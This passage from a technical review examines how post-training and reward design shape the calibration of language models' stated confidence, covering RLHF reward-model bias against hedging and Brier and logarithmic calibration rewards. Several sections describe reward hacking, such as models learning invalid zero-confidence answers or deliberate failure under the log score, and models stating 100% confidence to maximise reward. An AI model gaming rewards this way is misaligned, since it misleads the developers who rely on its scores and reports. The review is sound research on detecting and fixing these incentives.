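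OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plots the model's calibration before and after post-training and shows that it got worse. With only two points to compare, the plot cannot show which part of training caused the loss. The same limit applies to later work on open models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral model after pretraining, after supervised training on instructions and after DPO, and concluded that post-training can break calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models trained with DPO were less well calibrated than the same models after any of three corrections, including temperature scaling.

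*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) examined stated confidence separately from token probabilities. It confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities. The researchers then asked five chat models to write down the probability that their answer was right, and compared this number with how often ten samples agreed on an answer. Across three sets of questions, the written number had the lower calibration error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. For GPT-4, the error fell from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia, and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Asking for four candidate answers with a probability for each cut the TruthfulQA error further, to 0.198. The paper's version of ECE squares the gaps, so these figures are not comparable with others here.

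Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of probability from the same trained models, but did not measure stated confidence before and after RLHF. Ulmer and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as stated confidence becoming better calibrated after RLHF. The result shows that damage to the calibration of token probabilities need not affect stated confidence to the same extent, but it does not show whether preference training had inflated stated confidence too.

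One recent attempt to make a model miscalibrated had little effect. In an April 2026 paper with "calibration collapse" in its title, Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt, rewarding agreement with +1 and penalizing contradiction with −1. Expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral training on trivia and 0.103 after training to agree. The 0.103 figure was not statistically significantly different from either of the other two (p = 0.38 and 0.41).

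The experiment could not have isolated the effect of penalizing hedging in any case, because it rewarded both hedging (0.2) and words of certainty (up to 0.5), and because Sahoo measured the probabilities of the four answer letters instead of stated confidence. It does show how far from the optimum a short training run can end. With b = 0.1 and a reward gap of 2, the formula would multiply the odds of agreeing by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Sahoo attributes the weak effect to the small amount of training and to the model's resistance. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

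### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined whether overconfidence comes from the raters' choices. They sorted expressions of confidence into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", then counted both in four public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model.

Zhou and colleagues found weakeners, or hedges, in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In paired comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. So the raters disliked hedges without favouring expressions of certainty.

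A plain statement may already sound certain, so a rater who wants a confident reply doesn't need it to include "I'm certain". In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities or look them up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

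These counts do not isolate the effect of hedging, because the chosen and rejected texts also differed in other ways. A writer who hedges may also know less, and raters may have rejected the text for being wrong or vague. The differences are also small. The open-source project OpenAssistant published the reward model trained on these datasets, and that model had a much larger bias. On questions about capitals, its average score was 4.03 for plain phrasing, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain phrasing and weakeners would mean that raters choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. Short trivia answers look little like the texts the raters had compared, which may explain the exaggeration.

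Zhou and colleagues also compared stages of training in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The pretrained model and the one with supervised training produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model produced more strengtheners. This suggests that preference training was responsible, at least for those models, though it may not be the only cause. Ulmer and colleagues found more strengtheners than weakeners in three of four datasets for supervised instruction training. A model could pick up an assured tone from such examples before any rater compared its replies.

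### What reward models pay for

Leng and colleagues varied the stated confidence while keeping the reply the same. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test in which each pair has one reply that people chose and one they rejected, and added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended random scores to the replies, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, regardless of the replies' quality.

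When two copies of the same reply differed only in the appended confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the reply. When the researchers gave the chosen reply a low score and the rejected one a high score, the reward models picked the rejected reply far more often than they had without scores. The same bias appeared in ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and in the implicit reward of a DPO model.

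Because the copies were otherwise identical, this test does isolate a penalty for low confidence. The source of the penalty is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no requests for confidence scores or replies that state them, so the raters had never compared a "3" with a "9". The reward models must have picked up the bias from something else in the data, perhaps the dislike of weakeners that Zhou and colleagues found.

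If the reward rises with stated confidence for both good and bad replies, reporting 100% confidence gets the highest reward, whatever the real chance of being right.

Newer reward models have the same fault when the hedge is in words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five, including the model that then led the RewardBench2 leaderboard, on questions from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer was written in two ways, "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

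The reward models ranked the right answer above a direct wrong one less often when the right answer was hedged, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was smallest, at 9.4 points, for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. That model was often close to guessing, so it had less accuracy to lose. For the four newer models, the drop ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points.

Some penalty for hedging a right answer is reasonable, since a direct right answer is more useful. Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score instead, but mostly it did not. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the leading reward model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly only 2.4% of the time. It nearly always scored the direct version of a right answer higher, whether it could tell right from wrong (99.7% of cases) or could not (98.6%). One exception was a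 reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of questions.

Like the test with appended scores, this one isolates the penalty for hedging by matching the answers. However, win rates show only the sign and consistency of the reward gap, and the odds formula needs its size. A gap of 0.01 in favour of every direct answer would give a win rate of 100% but hardly change a model trained with b = 0.5.

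### Training with the price and without it

Leng and colleagues also trained language models, so their study is the most direct evidence on stated confidence. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with 20,480 prompts, and asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They kept the ordinary reward model in one run and tested fixes in two others.

The first repair retrained the reward model on four versions of each pair: the chosen reply with high and with low confidence, and the rejected reply with high and with low confidence. It rewarded the model for scoring high confidence above low on chosen replies, and low above high on rejected ones. The second left the reward model alone and changed the reward. It removed the confidence score s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, before computing the reward r for the bare reply. Then it compared r with m, a running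 average of recent rewards, and paid

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

High confidence thus earns a bonus on a reply that scores above average and incurs a penalty on one that scores below.

For Llama3-8B answering directly, without written reasoning, the expected calibration errors in percentage points were:

| Test | Before RLHF | PPO, no confidence prompts | PPO, ordinary reward model | Share of wrong answers in that run | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
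|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science (SciQ) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

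The most important comparison is between the ordinary and the retrained reward model, because the prompts were the same and only the reward model changed. Retraining it lowered ECE on all six tests, by 2 to 15 points. For a Mistral model, also answering directly, it lowered ECE on all six by 6 to 10 points. The penalty on low confidence therefore changes the confidence a trained model reports.

With the ordinary reward model, Llama's ECE almost equaled its share of wrong answers on every test. A model that always states 100% confidence would produce this result, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is its error rate. Llama's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on five of the tests and 0.497 on the sixth, about what a model would get by always reporting the same number. So Llama came very close to the report that the theory predicts is best under such a reward. Mistral's reports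 were less extreme.

PPO without any confidence prompts had more mixed effects. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B show ECE falling in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting the tests with written reasoning. This is partly because accuracy usually rose, which by itself shrinks the error of an overconfident model. On the science questions, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.1% while ECE fell by only 2.5 points, so stated confidence probably rose a little too. For Mistral answering directly, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but never by more than 1.7 points. Preference training thus did much more damage to stated confidence when the reward model scored responses that included a confidence number.

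Neither repair is a proper scoring rule. The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best strategy is to state full confidence when a reply is expected to beat the running average and no confidence otherwise. The retrained reward model was trained only to favor high scores on chosen replies and low scores on rejected ones, so it does not specifically reward writing 6 instead of 8. Both repairs also tie confidence to raters' approval, so a persuasive falsehood that raters would choose still gets a higher reward with a high confidence score attached.

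The results fit these limits. The repairs lowered the numbers, but AUROC on the six tests stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, roughly where it had been before RLHF. On school mathematics, where the model answered about one question in ten correctly, ECE stayed above 80 points even after the better repair.

Leng and colleagues had more success when they added the same confidence comparisons to DPO. For a Mistral model answering directly, ECE fell from 29 to 10 points on TruthfulQA and from 18 to 5 on common sense. Some of that drop came from the additional training data, since a control run on the same pairs without confidence scores reached 21 and 12. On the science questions, ECE rose slightly, from 8.5 to 9.7 points, but AUROC improved from 0.58 to 0.72, meaning the scores separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

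Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' penalty for hedging without retraining the models. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, and used the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. Removing each reply's component along that direction shrank the average penalty from 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

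The repaired scores also depended more on whether the reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, the leading model now scored the direct version of a right answer higher 65% of the time when it could make that distinction and 34% of the time when it could not, a reversal that the original scores did not show.

The method worked less reliably on explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label matched the reward model's ability to pick the right answer. For one model, removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leading model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because those directions also carried useful information about correctness. A half-strength correction left the leading model's correlation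 almost unchanged. They did not train a language model against any of the corrected reward models, so it is still unknown how much the correction would change stated confidence.

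## Rewards that count only correct answers, and adding a score for confidence

Unlike a human rater, a program that checks a mathematics answer takes no account of how confident the reply sounds. It returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0 for every stated confidence c. The expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and c has dropped out. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 per answer on average, whether it writes 60%, 99% or 3% beside its answers.

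A reward that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Damani and colleagues write that it encourages "overconfident guessing", but strictly it doesn't encourage overconfidence, since the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

Models trained with a reward that counts only correct answers are usually overconfident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not emerge from such a reward and that developers have to train for it. This conclusion does not settle whether the reward raises stated confidence or only fails to correct overconfidence the model already had.

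### How a flat reward could still raise confidence

Reinforcement learning reinforces whole replies, including any confidence number they contain. Suppose a share p of a model's replies to one question are right, and the average stated confidence is r for right replies and s for wrong ones. The overall average is then pr + (1 − p)s. All right replies get the same reward, so in the simplest case training shifts probability from wrong replies to right ones without changing the relative probabilities within each group. Raising accuracy by d then changes average confidence by d × (r − s).

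If a model states 95% confidence when it answers a question correctly and 90% when it answers incorrectly, raising its accuracy on that question from 40% to 80% also raises its average confidence from 92% to 94%, but its overconfidence shrinks from 52 points to 14. Any harm would come on other questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them and may also state higher confidence where its accuracy has not improved.

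Expected calibration error (ECE) alone can't show whether the reward changes a model's stated confidence or only fails to correct it, because ECE changes whenever accuracy does. A better test compares average stated confidence before and after training, using the same questions and prompt. An even better test would train two copies of a model on the right-or-wrong reward and include the confidence number in the updates for only one of them.

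Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) come close to the first test in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, then tested it on five problem sets. When the model stated its confidence, training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.372. If the model was overconfident nearly throughout, as errors this large suggest, its average stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95%. Training may therefore have pushed confidence up slightly, but most of the overconfidence was there before. AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so the model's stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

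Ma and colleagues conclude that the right-or-wrong reward makes overconfidence worse, and that this is unavoidable. As evidence, they report that the positive calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary ECE for the same probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the formula they give, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE, but both reported values do, so they must have computed it in some other way, and the rise is hard to interpret. Their theoretical argument is that the best policy under this reward puts all its probability on a single reply. That policy does earn the most reward possible, but if several replies are correct, splitting the probability among them in any way earns just as much.

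Tan and colleagues did have models state a confidence during training, and they compared eight rewards. The right-or-wrong reward generally produced the most overconfident models. But the other seven all penalise miscalibration, so this result fits either explanation.

### Ordinary training on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no instruction training, using GRPO without any penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training data were 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In separate runs, they used 15,000 mathematics problems.

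Each cell below gives accuracy and then ECE. The last column is for a reward with an added confidence score.

| Training and test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Added confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested with all the evidence | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested with evidence removed | 30.4%, 0.59 | 46.0%, 0.54 | 44.4%, 0.08 |
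| Trained on HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, five other tasks | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

The paper's summary says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for tasks outside the training data. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on HotpotQA and mathematics.

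A rise in the model's stated confidence explains both HotpotQA results. After ordinary training, ECE equalled the error rate on HotpotQA and on the other tasks, and AUROC was 0.50, so the model was stating about 100% nearly every time, as Llama did after preference training. Adding ECE to accuracy puts the starting model's average confidence at about 93% on both kinds of test, so confidence rose by about seven points on each. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, but it widened on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly moved.

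The reward probably did not cause those seven points. The ordinary run never asked for a confidence during training, so the replies contained no number to reinforce. Damani and colleagues also asked for confidence differently in the two tests. They instructed the starting model to analyse its confidence and include a number in its reply. They let the trained model answer first, then added the start of a sentence about its confidence for it to complete. When they told the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39 instead of 0.46, slightly better than the starting model's 0.40. The wording of the request can therefore account for the whole apparent increase.

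Two other models also changed little outside the training task. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 0.48 before and after ordinary training, and Qwen3-8B's went from 0.28 to 0.29. So most of the overconfidence in these experiments seems to have been there before training, and the reward did not correct it.

The model's replies contained clues about which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read the ordinary model's replies and predict whether they were right. On HotpotQA, its predictions had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The first model had not learned to report this information because its reward depended only on whether its answers were right.

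### Adding the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on q. Since the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

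The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, a model that reports honestly also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward for an honest report is −p(1 − p), which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

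*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same reward from decisions, much as Schervish built proper rules from them. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong, and a rejected one earns nothing. Adding up the results over all thresholds gives

right: ∫ from 0 to q of (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

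wrong: ∫ from 0 to q of (−t) dt = −q²/2

Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which are exactly the RLCR rewards, 1 − (1 − q)² and −q².

On HotpotQA with all the evidence, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and was only 0.9 points less accurate. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which could not have happened if the model had simply lowered every confidence score by the same amount. The new reward contributed much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 without the written analysis, while the ordinary model's was 0.34 even with it.

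In one example, all three models named the wrong person when asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The starting model stated 95% confidence, the ordinarily trained model 100%, and the RLCR model 25%.

The average ECE of 0.21 on other tasks combines overconfidence on some with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12.1% of the time and its ECE was 0.34. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because a model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence, because a model can't be overconfident by more than its error rate. The model seems to have kept reporting the middling confidence that suited its training questions, about half of which it got wrong. The ordinarily trained model had a better ECE on CommonsenseQA,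 0.09, because stating 100% every time is nearly right when 91% of the answers are correct.

RLCR may also reduce accuracy on hard problems. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% after ordinary training. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across all five problem sets, accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with ordinary training when both models stated their confidence.

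Some loss of accuracy would not be surprising, because p² gives little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising p, the chance of a right answer, from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the right-or-wrong reward but only 0.0075 to p². Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that if an overconfident model is more confident when it is right, steps that improve accuracy raise its confidence, while steps that improve calibration lower it. However, they hold accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, which ignores that higher accuracy itself makes an overconfident model better calibrated.

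Their remedy is to reward the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence number only for calibration. With this change, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.6% and ECE was 0.188, compared with an ECE of 0.224 for RLCR. But the calibration reward isn't proper, meaning that a model can score best by reporting something other than its true chance of being right. The reward penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a weighted average of whether this reply was right and the share of the model's replies to the question that were right. Suppose the weights are equal and the true chance is 70%. The target is then 85% for a right reply and 35% for a wrong one, and the model does best by reporting 85%, the more likely target.

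### Why the logarithmic score can favour a wrong answer

If another proper score replaced the Brier score in RLCR, the honest probability would still be the best report for any given answer, but the answer with the highest expected reward might no longer be the one most likely to be right.

Suppose the logarithmic score has the same weight as correctness, and the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. The expected reward for giving that answer and honestly reporting 40% is

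0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6 = −0.27

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0 for correctness and ln(1 − 0) = 0 for confidence, so its total is 0, which is better than −0.27. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt beats deliberate failure only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let the reward for a right answer be B, and let S₁(q) and S₀(q) be the confidence penalties for right and wrong answers. If the model reports honestly, a slight change in its report has no first-order effect on the expected reward. A small increase in p therefore matters only because it turns some wrong answers into right ones at the same stated confidence. The slope of the expected reward is

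B − (S₁(p) − S₀(p))

At low confidence, a right answer gets a larger confidence penalty than a wrong one, and the bonus B must be at least as large as this difference at every p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. If the weight of the Brier penalty were doubled, a bonus of 1 would be too small. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, a model whose chance of being right is below 27% loses expected reward by improving its answer slightly.

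Limiting the range of confidence solves the problem. If a developer treats every stated confidence below 1/203 as 1/203, and every one above 202/203 as 202/203, the logarithmic penalty can vary by at most ln 202, or about 5.3. Tan and colleagues show that dividing the penalty by this number makes it safe to combine with a bonus of 1.

Damani and colleagues tested the failure on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.02.

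On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. Yet most of the training questions lacked some of the evidence, so the model's chance of being right must often have been below 65%. One possible reason is that the HotpotQA prompt did not suggest deliberate failure, and training can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries. However, Tan and colleagues later found models failing on purpose in ordinary question sets.

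### Training only the confidence number

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to train the model's confidence but not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question, froze the answer, and trained only the confidence that followed. This fixes the chance of being right, so the logarithmic score needs no bonus for correctness.

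The model writes a whole number from 0 to 10 to state its confidence. To avoid infinite penalties, the logarithmic reward treats 0 as 0.1% and 10 as 99.9%. It still penalizes a wrong answer rated 10 three times as heavily as one rated 9, since ln 0.001 is −6.9 and ln 0.1 is −2.3. Reporting 10 is therefore best only when the chance of being right is above 97.8%. Under the Brier score, with 10 meaning 100%, that threshold would be 95%.

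Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. For comparison, they tested Leng and colleagues' two fixes, which rely on a reward model's scores, and got ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

The benefit carried over to some new subjects but not all. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

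In ConfTuner, Li and colleagues also train only the confidence number, but without reinforcement learning. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have to sample one number, score it and reinforce it accordingly. ConfTuner averages the penalty over every number the model might write, so each answer shows directly how to adjust all of their probabilities. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* identifies sampling as a weakness of the reinforcement learning methods and reports that the sampled numbers tend to collapse to a few distinct values. ConfTuner also takes much less computation. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions in four minutes on four graphics processors, while each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one processor of the same type.

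Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, which allows a rough comparison of ECE:

| Model | Before Rewarding Doubt | After | Before ConfTuner | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.190 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.430 | 0.355 |

The comparison favours Rewarding Doubt because it was trained on TriviaQA, while ConfTuner was trained only on HotpotQA. The teams also used different prompts and confidence scales, which probably explains why the starting figures differ. Even so, both methods brought Llama close to calibration and left Qwen with a much larger error than Llama. Under both scores, a model does best by reporting its honest probability, so the choice of score can't explain Qwen's larger error.

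ConfTuner's published averages include HotpotQA, which it was trained on, so its results on new tasks are weaker than those averages. Averaged over the other four tasks, Llama's ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125 and Qwen's from 0.315 to 0.254.

Training only a model's confidence estimates can also calibrate them without giving the model much ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier penalty only to the uncertainty analysis and confidence number of their ordinarily trained HotpotQA model. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that ordinary training may have left the model's outputs too similar to learn from, and that training accuracy and calibration together may help with both.

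The confidence score can come from a different model than the answer. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.111, compared with 0.261 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

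## Grading that charges for wrong answers, and whether models respond

A grader can penalize wrong answers without asking for a confidence number by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. The model then only has to decide whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose grading benchmarks this way in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, because they think the usual scoring teaches models to guess.

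### Why accuracy scoring favours guessing

Accuracy scoring, like the right-or-wrong reward in training, favours guessing because abstaining scores zero and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up selecting models that guess, because they use benchmark scores to choose data and algorithms as well as finished models. They also prove that a calibrated pretrained model generates false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. Models therefore make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even when the training text contains no errors.

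To show how accuracy can favour the less reliable model, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

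When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse their ranking. GPT-5-mini also mostly skipped questions it would have gotten wrong. When it was told never to abstain, the share of questions it answered rose by 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 6, so about one in ten of its guesses on the questions it had skipped was right.

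Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards treat abstention. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a plausible falsehood may score higher than "I don't know". The survey is small and covers only prominent tests. The researchers note that HELM, a large collection of tests behind one of the leaderboards, also includes some in which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer.

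### How a charge sets the answer threshold

With an error charge of L, an answer that has probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, so answering beats abstaining when p is above

t = L ÷ (1 + L)

| Error charge L | Answer threshold t | Expected score for an answer 80% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | answer |
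| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | abstain |

A grader can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns the scores into 1, −L and 0, where L = t/(1 − t) is the penalty for a wrong answer. The 2025 preprint of *Why language models hallucinate* gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

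The charge changes the decision to answer, but not the probability that a truthful model should state. In every row of the table, the model should say that its answer is 80% likely to be right. A charge of 3 doesn't change that report because the score doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Tripling the Brier penalty on wrong answers, by contrast, would lower the report that scores best from 80% to 57%.

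For the same reason, the penalty doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly. Even if the grader counted an answer only when the stated confidence was above t, this would be Schervish's mixture with all the weight on one threshold, so an honest report would score no better than any other number on the same side of t. Testing a model at several penalties reveals more. If a model follows the rule and answers a question at penalties of 1 and 3 but not at 9, its probability of being right must be between 75% and 90%. The preprint calls this ability to adjust abstention to any stated threshold behavioural calibration.

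Abstention can also raise a model's average stated confidence without changing its confidence in any given answer. As the penalty for wrong answers rises, a model that follows the rule answers fewer questions, leaving only those it is surest about, so the average goes up. To find out whether a penalty skews the reports, a researcher has to compare stated confidence on the same questions.

### Telling the model what an error costs

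Many earlier tests penalized errors without telling the model. The preprint points out that no model can then score best under every penalty unless it is always right, because a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one does better when it is low. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are questions that come with their scoring rule. Candidates in some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise known in advance that they would lose points for wrong answers.

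In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on all of SimpleQA with four leading models. For a 75% threshold, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

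In each cell below, the first number is the average score without this consistency check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, question only | Charge of 1, not stated | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Charge of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
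| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised every score, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. Penalizing errors is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile. With an open rubric, where the prompt states the penalty, the check also improves accuracy, but only because the prompt forbids abstaining when the penalty is zero, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

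Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score by 0.20, GPT-5's by 0.13, Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.07 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.03. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

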